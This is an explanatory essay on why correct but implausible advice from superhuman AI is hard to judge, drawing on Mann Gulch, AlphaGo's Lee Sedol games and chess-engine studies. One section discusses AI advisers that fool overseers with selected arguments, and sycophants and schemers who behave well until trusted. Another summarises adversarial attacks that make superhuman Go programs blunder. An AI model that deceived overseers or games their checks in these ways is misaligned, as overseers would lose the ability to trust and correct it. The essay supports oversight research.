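# Superhuman Foresight in AI Advice: Why Correct but Implausible Recommendations Are Hard to Evaluate

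## Why correct advice can look wrong

An adviser who knows more or looks further ahead than the person they advise will sometimes give correct advice that looks like a mistake to that person. Experts and their clients have always had this problem. It now arises with artificial intelligence (AI) too, because some AI systems outperform people at the tasks people consult them about. Someone deciding whether to follow such a system's recommendation may be unable to tell whether it is better than their own idea or simply wrong.

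Correct advice from a person can also look wrong, as it did during a wildfire in Montana. On August 5, 1949, a fire in a small valley called Mann Gulch was overtaking 16 firefighters as they hurried uphill through dry grass. When the flames were about 50 yards behind, the foreman, Wagner Dodge, stopped, lit the grass with a match, and pleaded with his men to join him in the patch that was burning off, because the main fire would have nothing left to burn there. Rothermel (1993), in *Mann Gulch Fire*, reconstructed the last minutes from survivors' accounts and models of fire spread, and estimated that the men hesitated for 15 seconds at most. None of them stayed with Dodge, who lay down in the ashes and lived. Two others climbed through a gap in the rocks to the ridge and survived, and the remaining thirteen died.

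Several things help explain why nobody obeyed Dodge. Karl Weick (1993), in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, pointed out that Dodge had apparently lit his fire in the middle of the only escape route the men could see. The noise was deafening, and they hardly knew their foreman. A Forest Service board later concluded that the men would have lived if they had followed him. That is a judgement about something that never happened, and the best evidence for it is that Dodge himself survived. Firefighters now learn the escape fire as a tactic.

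Dodge's order was implausible advice, meaning advice that the recipient, based on their own knowledge, thinks is probably wrong. Implausibility depends on the recipient as well as the advice, so a firefighter trained today would find the same order sensible. A person can check such advice by outcome, by reasons or by record. Checking by outcome means seeing what happens after someone follows the advice or, for a prediction, after the predicted date. Checking by reasons means examining the argument or evidence for the advice, and checking by record means asking how often the adviser was right on earlier questions. The crew at Mann Gulch could do none of these. They would learn the outcome within a minute, when it would be too late to choose again, nobody could explain anything over the noise, and the men had little experience with Dodge to weigh against what they saw.

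### What a short view misses

Correct advice can look wrong when its benefits come later than the recipient can foresee. For example, if a chess player gives up a queen to force checkmate four moves later, a spectator who calculates only two moves ahead sees just the lost queen. An adviser that looks further ahead than the recipient will often recommend what the recipient would have chosen anyway, and then the advice is hardly needed. The extra foresight is useful only when the adviser recommends something the recipient would not have chosen, so its most valuable advice is also the most likely to look like a mistake.

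Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, used two programs to evaluate 820 chess moves that users of the website Lichess had marked as brilliant. Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any human, while Maia imitates human players of fairly modest strength. The researchers varied the number of positions each program examined from 10 to 100,000. After 10 positions, the brilliant moves tended to look worse than ordinary good moves. As the programs examined more positions, the brilliant moves' estimated chance of winning rose, and under Leela it peaked above that of the other moves. Maia's estimates began very low and stayed well below Leela's even at 100,000 positions.

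People already admired these moves, so we can't tell from the data how often a move that looks bad turns out to be brilliant. Most moves that look terrible to a quick search presumably are terrible, which makes it hard for the recipient of such a recommendation to recognize an exception. This difficulty became famous when AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made its move 37 against a champion.

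Outside board games, an adviser may rely on facts that the recipient has never heard of. In a board game, both sides know the rules, and a slow player with enough time could follow a line of play to its end. In *strong uncontainability*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a person from the 10th century who has to guess how people of the 20th would cool a house. They might propose building it somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but they would not propose an air conditioner. Even if they imagined its exact blueprint, they would not expect it to work until somebody told them how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

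*Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, moves the observer to the 11th century and adds the condition that they see a sketch of the machine, but nobody runs the machine or explains it. Running it would let the observer judge the design by its outcome, and an explanation would let them judge it by the reasons behind it. Without either, they can only ask whether this stranger's earlier sketches produced machines that worked.

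Yudkowsky gives two arguments for expecting to be in the observer's position often. Some domains, such as human psychology, are rich and only partly understood, and past discoveries in them came as surprises. Every earlier century also lacked physical laws that a later one used, and it would be odd if ours were the first to have them all. But people do know some domains thoroughly. No adviser will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents or find a startling new move in tic-tac-toe. So a recipient can sometimes reject implausible advice outright, because solid knowledge rules it out. Telling solid knowledge from mere familiarity is harder, because people can feel sure in either case, as the 10th-century householder probably did about how heat behaves.

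### Trusting a planner without following the plan

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into a related problem when he tried to write about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author cannot work out the thoughts of a much cleverer character. Yudkowsky generalized this, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play, so the claim does not cover tic-tac-toe.

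You can predict with some confidence that Deep Blue will beat a weaker player, even if you can't predict its moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport by a local friend in a strange city. You don't know which way the friend will turn at each junction, but you expect to arrive because you believe the friend wants you to catch your flight and knows the way. If either belief is wrong, an odd turn should worry you. With an AI system, the first belief amounts to assuming that the system is aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims its developers or users intended.

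A thought experiment in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* shows that how you interpret a surprising move depends on what you believe about the player. Suppose that on every turn you write down how likely you think each of Deep Blue's possible moves is, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your list. On any single turn you assign the same probabilities to both programs' moves, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that it found something you missed and that your position is worse than you believed. A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad one, so you expect to win sooner.

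People seldom know for certain which kind of player is advising them, so they have to infer it, partly from how strange the recommendation seems.

### What one surprising claim does to trust

Suppose a recipient thinks a claim has a 2% chance of being true, and an adviser known to endorse 98% of true claims and 2% of false ones endorses it. The recipient's estimate should rise only to 50%. Out of 10,000 claims like this one, 200 are true and 9,800 are false. The adviser endorses 196 of the true claims (98% of 200) and 196 of the false ones (2% of 9,800), so an endorsed claim is as likely to be false as true.

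Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the same answer using odds. The recipient starts with odds of 1 to 49 that the claim is true. The adviser's endorsement is 49 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (0.98 divided by 0.02), so the odds become even. An endorsement from a very good adviser therefore raises the probability from 2% to only 50%.

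Now let the adviser itself be in doubt. The recipient thinks it 90% likely that the adviser is honest, in which case it is right 99% of the time, and 10% likely that it is a liar, in which case it is wrong 99% of the time. Someone asks it about the 2% claim, and it asserts that the claim is true. In 100,000 such situations, these are the numbers of assertions that the recipient should expect:

| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
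|---|---|---|
| Honest adviser | 1,782 assertions in 1,800 cases | 882 assertions in 88,200 cases |
| Liar | 2 assertions in 200 cases | 9,702 assertions in 9,800 cases |

That makes 12,368 assertions. The claim is true in 1,784 of them, and the adviser is honest in 2,664. Hearing the assertion therefore raises the recipient's probability that the claim is true from 2% to about 14%, and lowers their probability that the adviser is honest from 90% to about 22%. If the recipient had been certain of the adviser's honesty, the probability of the claim would have risen to 67%.

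The recipient's suspicion is reasonable. Most claims that deserve a 2% estimate are false, and when a claim is false, a liar almost always asserts it. An honest adviser would assert such a claim in about 3 cases out of 100, and a liar in about 97, so liars make these claims roughly 33 times as often. An honest adviser with surprising news still falls under the same suspicion, because the recipient cannot tell it from a liar when it makes the claim. A second, unrelated claim of the same kind would reduce the recipient's belief that the adviser is honest to below 1%.

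Telling people what they already expect makes them trust an adviser more. If the adviser asserts a claim the recipient already considers 98% likely, the recipient's confidence that the adviser is honest rises from 90% to 99.7%, even though the recipient has learned almost nothing about the world. An adviser that wanted to stay trusted would therefore have reason to withhold its most valuable information, and rewarding plausible answers during training can push an AI system in the same direction.

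Doubt about an adviser's competence has much of the same harmful effect as doubt about its motives. If we replace the liar in the example with an incompetent adviser that answers at random, the same assertion leaves belief in the adviser's honesty at 35% and belief in the claim at 25%.

Checking the outcome would repair nearly all of the damage to the adviser's reputation. If the surprising claim later proves true, the recipient should be 99.9% confident that the adviser was honest, since only 2 of the 1,784 true assertions came from the liar. But if the recipient refuses to act on the advice, there may never be an outcome to check, and the adviser's reputation then stays damaged.

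Philosophers have built formal models of this kind, and *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people behave as the models predict. In one experiment, 131 people rated the reliability of a source from 0 to 10, then rated it again after learning what the source had claimed. Unexpected claims, such as a nurse calling valium one of the best remedies for a severe cough, lowered the rating by 1.1 points on average, and expected claims raised it by about half a point. In a repeat with 79 people, expected claims again raised the rating, but unexpected claims lowered it by only 0.2 points, which could not be distinguished from no change. The loss of trust after a surprising claim is therefore better established in the formal models than in people's actual judgments.

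### An adviser that picks its own arguments

In those calculations somebody else chose the question, but advisers usually choose what to recommend. This creates a further problem, which the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano described in an essay called "Adequate oversight". Suppose an adviser searches through many possible actions and brings the one with the most favourable argument to the overseer, the person or process that decides whether to accept an AI system's output. That action will tend to be one the adviser knows more about than the overseer does, or one whose argument is misleading, because special knowledge and errors in an action's favour can both make the case for it unusually strong.

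Suppose 1 in 100 bad actions has an argument good enough to fool a particular overseer. An adviser that proposes one bad action at random will fool the overseer 1% of the time. If it searches 100 bad actions for a persuasive case, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and with 500 the chance is above 99%, even though the overseer's skill hasn't changed. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a sincere adviser can be convinced by its own best argument. Someone who has judged ordinary arguments well for years may therefore badly overestimate how well they will judge arguments selected by a long search.

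Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why an overseer is not necessarily safe just because it is cleverer than the adviser. Suppose a strong agent decides what reward a weaker agent gets for each action. The weaker agent has reason to do what the strong one wants only if the reward is, from the weaker agent's point of view, an efficient estimate of the action's real value. Roughly, this means the weaker agent cannot foresee where the estimate will be too generous. It often can foresee this, because it knows how it produced the action. For example, a teacher may know far more than a pupil and still not know that the pupil copied an essay.

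When AI systems surpass people, the overseer is less capable than the system. In a 2021 guest post on the blog Cold Takes, Ajeya Cotra compared this to an eight-year-old who has inherited a $1 trillion company and must hire an adult to run it, without résumés or references. Some applicants are "saints" who want to help, some are "sycophants" who will do whatever pleases the child in the short run, and others are "schemers" who want the company for themselves.

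The child can ask the applicants to explain their strategies, but cannot tell which strategy is good and will pick the one that sounds best. The child can look for an adult who makes the same decisions the child would, but a company run the way an eight-year-old would run it will soon fail. A trial period doesn't solve the problem either, because the sycophant will spend it making the child happy and the schemer will behave perfectly until the job is secure. The child therefore cannot check an applicant's reasons, and the applicant knows how to arrange the outcomes and record that the child can observe.

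Cotra calls the analogy imperfect, and some researchers think it treats AI systems too much like people, because a system may have no long-term goals and so no reason to scheme. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky, who runs the blog, listed some resources the child might have that the story leaves out. The child might be able to read minds (the counterpart is research that examines an AI system's internal workings), or might hire someone with narrow powers. The applicants could also criticise one another, so the child would only have to verify simple facts. Researchers have developed this idea as AI debate.

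### Accepting too much and accepting too little

People who receive advice can err by accepting wrong advice, called over-reliance, or by rejecting right advice, called under-reliance. The men at Mann Gulch under-relied. Psychologists often study both errors with the judge-advisor framework, in which one party gives advice and another decides what to do with it. A common measure is how often people change their first answer to match the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that such measures describe how much people rely on an AI system but aren't enough to establish whether they rely on it when they should.

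Most proposed remedies aim to reduce over-reliance. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three of them on 400 people, who answered hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, some of it deliberately wrong, and answered again. Some participants saw a warning to verify the advice, some saw highlighting on the words the model was least certain about, and others received guidance without a direct answer.

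The remedies reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely less on all advice, including good advice. Only the warning improved people's choices overall, and only on the logic questions. Participants also tended to gain more confidence after a wrong decision about whether to trust the advice than after a right one. These were favourable conditions, since the researchers had chosen problems that an ordinary person could work through with some effort.

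The conflict between avoiding over-reliance and avoiding under-reliance is sharper when advice is implausible. The first adviser endorsed 392 claims, 196 true and 196 false, to which the recipient had assigned a probability of 2%. Because these claims all look equally unlikely, the recipient cannot sort them by plausibility. Accepting them all would mean 196 errors of over-reliance, and rejecting them all would mean 196 errors of under-reliance. A stricter standard of plausibility would only replace errors of over-reliance with errors of under-reliance. To do better, the recipient needs further evidence about the individual claims.

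Christiano described the same choice on the 80,000 Hours podcast. An AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether the results are good. Or they can refuse because they do not understand it, which Christiano describes as "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do". The more the system's understanding of physics exceeds theirs, the more they lose by refusing whatever they cannot follow.

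## AlphaGo's move 37 and what its result proved

Testing advice that nobody understands by following it is much easier in a board game than with a particle accelerator. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis (2016) announced that each player would have two hours of thinking time plus three one-minute overtime periods, and that the prize would be $1 million. AlphaGo won every game except the fourth.

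The most famous move was move 37 of game 2. Playing Black, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above a white stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Go players call this a shoulder hit and use it to press an opponent's stone towards the edge. They had learned not to play it on the fifth line, because that leaves the opponent a lot of territory along the edge. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo five months earlier, said the move "goes against all conventional teaching", in remarks that Google Arts & Culture published. AlphaGo's training had begun with predicting human moves, so it could also estimate the chance that a person would play there, which Google gave as 1 in 10,000.

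Hassabis recalled in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that professional commentators first thought move 37 was a mistake. Halfway through the game they still could not tell who was ahead, although AlphaGo already estimated that it was likely to win, according to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). Lee resigned after nearly five hours. He said he had never felt that he was leading, and in the British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) he called AlphaGo's game "near-perfect". He had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but move 37 changed his mind. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he said in a comment that Google DeepMind displays on its website.

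### Where the foresight came from

AlphaGo could not try every possible sequence of moves. With 36 stones on the board, a player has 325 empty points to choose from, and there are about 34 million possible sequences for the next three moves. A neural network called the policy network narrowed the search by suggesting promising moves. (A policy is a rule, learned or given, for choosing an action in each situation.) If a program follows only the five most promising moves at each turn, the 34 million sequences shrink to 125. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on 30 million moves by skilled human players, until it could predict the next move 57% of the time. The previous record was 44%, according to Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble*.

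The game may go on for another 200 moves after those sequences end, so AlphaGo also had to judge the positions they led to. It used a second network, the value network, which had learned from games AlphaGo played against itself and estimated the chance of winning from any position. Researchers call such an estimate a value function. It gives the expected final result from a given position if a given policy is followed from there on.

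The search combined the two networks. It tried a suggested move, then a likely reply, and so on, until the value network scored the resulting position. That score counted for or against the first move. Moves that led to good scores got more of the remaining search time, even if the policy network had initially rated them low. A program trained on human games could therefore arrive at a move that a human would almost never choose.

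Hassabis wrote that about a hundred moves after move 37, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. AlphaGo almost certainly hadn't calculated that far ahead. Much of its foresight came from the value network, which condensed the results of many earlier games into a single number. A spectator trying to check the reasons for the move could at best have seen that number and some sample continuations that stopped long before the end of the game.

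### How much one win can show

Lee resigned game 2, but AlphaGo's win was only weak evidence that move 37 was good, because a strong player can win despite a mistake. Suppose AlphaGo would win 80% of the time if the move was good and 60% of the time if it was bad, and a commentator gave the move a 10% chance of being good. By Bayes' rule, the win should raise that estimate to only about 13%. These percentages are illustrative, but a single early move seldom changes a player's chance of winning by much more than 20 percentage points.

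People had better reasons than AlphaGo's win to change their minds about move 37. They watched the stone become useful, so they could understand its purpose in hindsight. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), an analysis on the Go study website AI Sensei, also found that KataGo, a later and stronger program, would have played the same move after one preliminary exchange of stones. Like AlphaGo, KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it could share some of AlphaGo's misjudgements, but its agreement is still better evidence about the move than the result of one game.

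### The mistakes in game 4

Three days after move 37, AlphaGo played an odd move that really was a mistake. Lee, playing white, had used move 78 to wedge a stone between two black ones. Google put the chance of a person playing that move at 1 in 10,000 also. Hassabis explained on Twitter that AlphaGo went wrong with its next move, number 79. AlphaGo's value network still estimated its chance of winning at around 70% at that point, and the estimate did not drop sharply until move 87, according to WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016).

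AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, cancelled the next day's activities so that the team could find out what had gone wrong. They looked for a bug and found none (IT Brew, *Where does AlphaGo go now*, 2025). Silver had already suggested to the press after the game that AlphaGo "may have holes in its knowledge" because it learned for itself, and said the team needed strong players to find them (The Korea Times, 2017).

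After the estimate fell, AlphaGo began to play moves that made no sense. The Go programmer Anders Kierulf (2016), in *Wishful Thinking*, singled out moves 87 and 161, which were threats that Lee could easily refute. Such threats lose points or at least use up later opportunities. Kierulf pointed out that AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning rather than its margin, which worked well only while that chance was good. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

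Commentators called Lee's move 78 brilliant. Garlock's *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (2016) reported that by the next day one of them, the American professional Michael Redmond, had reviewed the game carefully and was convinced that the move didn't work. Years later, AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) also concluded that it didn't, because KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead. So the move won the game even though a correct reply would have defeated it. Lee chose well against AlphaGo, but anyone who judged the move by the result alone would have thought it sounder than it was.

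### Telling brilliant moves from blunders

A spectator who relied on AlphaGo's record would have trusted move 79. An earlier version had won 494 of 495 games against other programs and all five against Fan, and AlphaGo had just beaten Lee three times. Business Insider's *Humanity's best Go player finally beat Google's DeepMind computer* noted that commentators had wondered throughout the match whether AlphaGo's unusual moves were mistakes, and that they usually weren't.

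AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was no better as a warning. In game 5 AlphaGo made an exchange that let a group of its stones die, and it looked like another disaster. In *Challenge Match*, his commentary on the games, Fan checked the data and concluded that AlphaGo had not been confused as it was in game 4, because its estimate had barely changed. The estimate then rose above 70% by move 68 and reached 92% by move 144. But the estimate had also been high when AlphaGo made its fatal mistake in game 4, so a steady estimate could not have reassured anyone in game 5 until later moves showed the difference.

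Strong players could also test an odd move by looking for a reply that would punish it. This would have exposed moves 87 and 161 quickly. The commentators had a well-established rule of thumb against move 37 but no refutation, which should have made them less sure it was a mistake. But the test can miss a real mistake. Redmond and the DeepMind team were still working out the next morning what had gone wrong at move 79. An expert could therefore have recognised the late blunders of game 4 as they happened, but probably not move 79, the mistake that lost it. The test can also flag a move that does no harm. In game 5 Lee had a reply that killed the stones, yet the dead stones helped AlphaGo make a large profit elsewhere. Fan acknowledged that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game sooner, so even afterwards it was hard to say whether the exchange was clever or merely harmless.

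### Weaknesses behind a superb record

Go programs became much stronger after 2016, but they still had weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at settings that made it stronger than any human. They won by luring it into serious blunders but were otherwise poor players that ordinary amateurs beat easily, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out. Human experts could learn the strategy and consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. The strategy also worked against other superhuman Go programs that these opponents had not trained against.

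KataGo's developers responded by adding dangerous positions like these to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the result, and new opponents still beat the strongest KataGo networks. One won 91% of its games against the strongest network from the end of 2023, using a different trick that led KataGo to repeatedly give away two stones. KataGo examined about 512 positions per move in those games, and the trick worked less well when KataGo examined many more. A human expert could also reproduce these attacks. No later defence appears to have fixed the weakness.

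An adviser's record covers only the questions it has faced so far. If a program has won 1,000 games in a row against strong players, we can be 95% confident that it will lose fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such games, assuming that the next game is like the earlier ones. An opponent who deliberately steers towards unfamiliar positions breaks that assumption, and a user can break it unintentionally by asking a new kind of question. KataGo's failures surprised people because its record was excellent evidence about normal games.

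### What professionals learned

Professional players quickly took up AlphaGo's ideas. A year after the match, the world champion Zhou Ruiyang said that "no move is impossible to play anymore" and that players were trying styles nobody had tried before (Google DeepMind, 2017).

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) looked for this change in more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's choice, and rated a decision as better when the gap was smaller. This required generating 58 billion alternative game patterns. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and those moves became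 associated with better decisions.

The researchers suggest that the programs freed players from tradition and encouraged them to explore, which "may have improved their decision-making". The study compares periods, so other changes in how professionals train could account for part of the improvement. It also uses a Go program to measure the quality of moves, so a player who memorised the openings such a program rates highly would score better without necessarily understanding them. Still, if players had merely become more reckless, their new moves should have scored worse. Professionals probably learned something real from moves they would once have dismissed.

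### Why Go could settle the matter

People could eventually agree about move 37 because Go has an agreed measure of success. The rules determine the winner, and both players want to win. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) make this point in *MONA*, which argues for a way of training AI systems on human approval. Without such a measure, people may see exactly what followed from advice and still disagree about whether the advice was good.

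A game of Go also ends within hours, while everyone still remembers what the adviser recommended and what they thought of it. Failure does no harm, so DeepMind could safely let AlphaGo play moves that nobody understood. When AlphaGo blundered in game 4, DeepMind lost a game and learned about a weakness.

Finally, players can replay Go from any position as often as they like. This helps because no one can tell from a single result how the game would have gone after a different move. Two copies of a program could start from the position before move 37 and play 80 games with AlphaGo's choice and 80 with the move a professional preferred. If the true chances of winning were 80% and 60%, as in the earlier illustration, this test would detect the difference about four times out of five. A computer could play the extra games needed to detect a smaller difference.

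Most important decisions outside games lack harmless failure and repetition, and many also lack a clear measure of success and a quick result. The firefighters at Mann Gulch had a clear measure of success and a quick result, but no second try. A city that asks an AI system where to build a flood barrier may meet none of the four conditions. Its residents may disagree about how much to spend on protection, the flood that tests the barrier may not come for 40 years, people may drown if the advice was wrong, and the city will build only one barrier. A delivery company, however, can test an AI system's strange-looking routes much as a Go player tests a move, by sending some vans on those routes and others on the usual ones for a month and comparing the times.

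## Chess players who learn from or follow an engine

Go professionals took up AlphaGo's ideas largely on their own. In chess, researchers have tried to teach top players ideas from a superhuman program, and measured what happens when players follow moves they don't understand. Chess suits such experiments because its programs, known as engines, have long been stronger than any human, so players have little reason to doubt an engine's advice.

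Chess players who learn why an engine's odd move works can check the reasons for themselves. If they can't find out why, they have to rely on the engine's track record and then play on from a position they would not have chosen.

### Finding ideas inside AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach leading grandmasters ideas that AlphaZero had discovered. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess only by playing against itself. The researchers suspected that it had knowledge human players lacked, and cited AlphaGo's move 37 as an example of such knowledge in Go.

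The researchers first checked whether AlphaZero's games contained patterns missing from human games. AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into long lists of numbers, one per layer. They fed it 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, which has 16,384 numbers, the lists for AlphaZero's positions varied in 8,269 independent ways and those for the grandmasters' positions in 7,857. This rough measure suggested that AlphaZero's games did contain such patterns.

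The researchers next tried to isolate individual concepts without knowing in advance what they were. They represented each concept as a set of weights on the numbers in a layer. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

To find the weights, they took the continuation that AlphaZero's search rated best and several that it rated lower, and looked for weights that gave the best one a higher score at every step. (If a plan works by avoiding something, the best continuation should score lower instead.) Of the sets of weights that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest total size, which makes most of the weights zero and removes irrelevant information.

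Suppose the network used only three numbers, and that the preferred continuation led to 5, 2 and 1 while a rejected one led to 1, 2 and 4. Only the first number is higher in the preferred continuation, so the method would put all the weight on that number. Real concepts had to satisfy many such comparisons at once.

The researchers focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, a gap at which the stronger player scores about 61% of the points on average. The ideas that separated them were therefore ones AlphaZero learned late in its training.

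This produced many candidate concepts, some familiar and some that applied to only one position. The first filter tested whether another program could learn each concept. The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained the pupil on some of those positions and tested it on others. It learned faster from the concept's positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

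A second filter tested novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept from patterns in grandmasters' games and from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns consistently gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 18 in every 1,000 candidates survived both filters. Because the novelty test is statistical, a surviving concept may still resemble something a human player has thought of.

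### Teaching four grandmasters

The human pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. In the first round, they tried to find the best move on their own. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and predicted continuation, but nobody named the concepts or explained them in words. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

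| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they found AlphaZero's move in 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the defences around Black's king, although the detour seems to waste time by giving Black a free move. In the continuation AlphaZero expected, White later gives up a queen, usually valued at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop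 worth 6 together. White stands better after this sacrifice, but would be lost if the pawn were still on its old square.

A strong player who sees the continuation can check these reasons, and so can accept the bishop move without relying on AlphaZero's record. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. They called another move from the same concept useful but said the plan behind it was "not natural". The researchers found the concept hard to put into words.

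Four players are too few to establish how well such teaching works. Scores changed on ten concepts. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen by chance about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain, 0.85 puzzles per concept, was statistically significant, but they describe the study as a proof of concept.

The researchers also did not compare these players with grandmasters who had practised on unrelated positions. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the lesson may only have taught the players to expect strange moves. The researchers think that expecting strange moves probably had little effect, since players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway. The experiment also did not measure whether players who matched AlphaZero's choices more often went on to win more games.

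Even after the lesson, the grandmasters missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves. They were studying concepts that another program had been able to learn from examples, and the researchers had recruited players this strong because they expected the ideas to be just within their reach. So a few hours of study can be enough for a world-class player to understand some moves that would have looked wrong before. Most of AlphaZero's chess knowledge may be harder to teach, and a club player might learn much less from the same examples.

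### Following a move without understanding it

Most people who consult an engine see only its move and perhaps a short continuation. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, at the business school INSEAD and the University of Pennsylvania, studied how this affects the rest of the game. About 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles, played full games for the study. In some games an AI tool showed the best move at certain critical moments. In others it flagged such moments without suggesting a move, and in the rest it gave no help.

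Players who were shown the best move did better on that move, but they made more mistakes on the moves that followed and took longer over them. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* calls this the "uncharted waters" effect. Flags improved the immediate decision by less, but players who got them also did better on the moves that followed.

Both flags and shown moves led to better results than no help, so the later mistakes did not cancel the benefit of seeing the best move. A player who cared only about winning the current game would therefore do well to accept the engine's move, even without understanding it. Expert players got over 70% as much benefit from flags as from shown moves, while novices gained less from flags.

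The researchers think the mistakes happened because seeing the answer interrupted the players' thinking and reduced their effort. One participant said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." Working out a move usually involves considering the opponent's replies and forming some idea of what to do next. A player who copies the move has to start this work a move later, with the clock running. This would also explain why flags, which made players think longer at the critical moment, had the opposite effect.

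A flag has another advantage when the best move is implausible, because the player never has to accept a move that looks wrong to them. But it helps only if they can find the right move once they know it is there. A chess puzzle works like a flag, because the solver knows that the position contains something worth finding. The grandmasters knew they were solving puzzles and still missed three-quarters of AlphaZero's moves before the lesson, so a flag would often have been useless for moves that strange.

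Reduced effort may not be the whole explanation. The engine's move could also lead to a position that is good for an engine but that a person would struggle to play, however hard they had been thinking.

### The best move for this player

An engine rates a move on the assumption that strong play follows. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, proposed a simple model of how often people can meet that assumption. Suppose a player is choosing between the two best moves, and the better one is worth Δ hundredths of a pawn more. The chance of choosing it is

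1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)),

where Δ₀ is roughly the smallest difference that the player can reliably notice. Barthelemy set it at 100 for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts.

If the better move is worth half a pawn more, the formula gives a beginner a 62% chance of finding it, an intermediate player 73% and an expert 99%. The chances of finding four such moves in a row are 15%, 29% and 97%. Barthelemy's values for Δ₀ are rough estimates, and real players often have more than two moves to consider. But in the model, small differences in skill compound over a sequence of moves.

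Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, worked out what an adviser should do about this. They distinguish two versions of a move's action-value, Q(s, a), which is the expected final result if a player in position s makes move a and then follows a given policy. The engine's version uses the best later moves the engine can find, while the human version uses the moves this particular person tends to play.

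An adviser that can step in only once should recommend the move with the highest human action-value, Q(s, a), which is the expected result if the person plays move a in position s and makes every later move alone. The benefit of the advice is Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the expected result without help. The adviser should save its recommendation for the position where this difference is largest, but during a live game it has to guess whether a better opportunity will come later.

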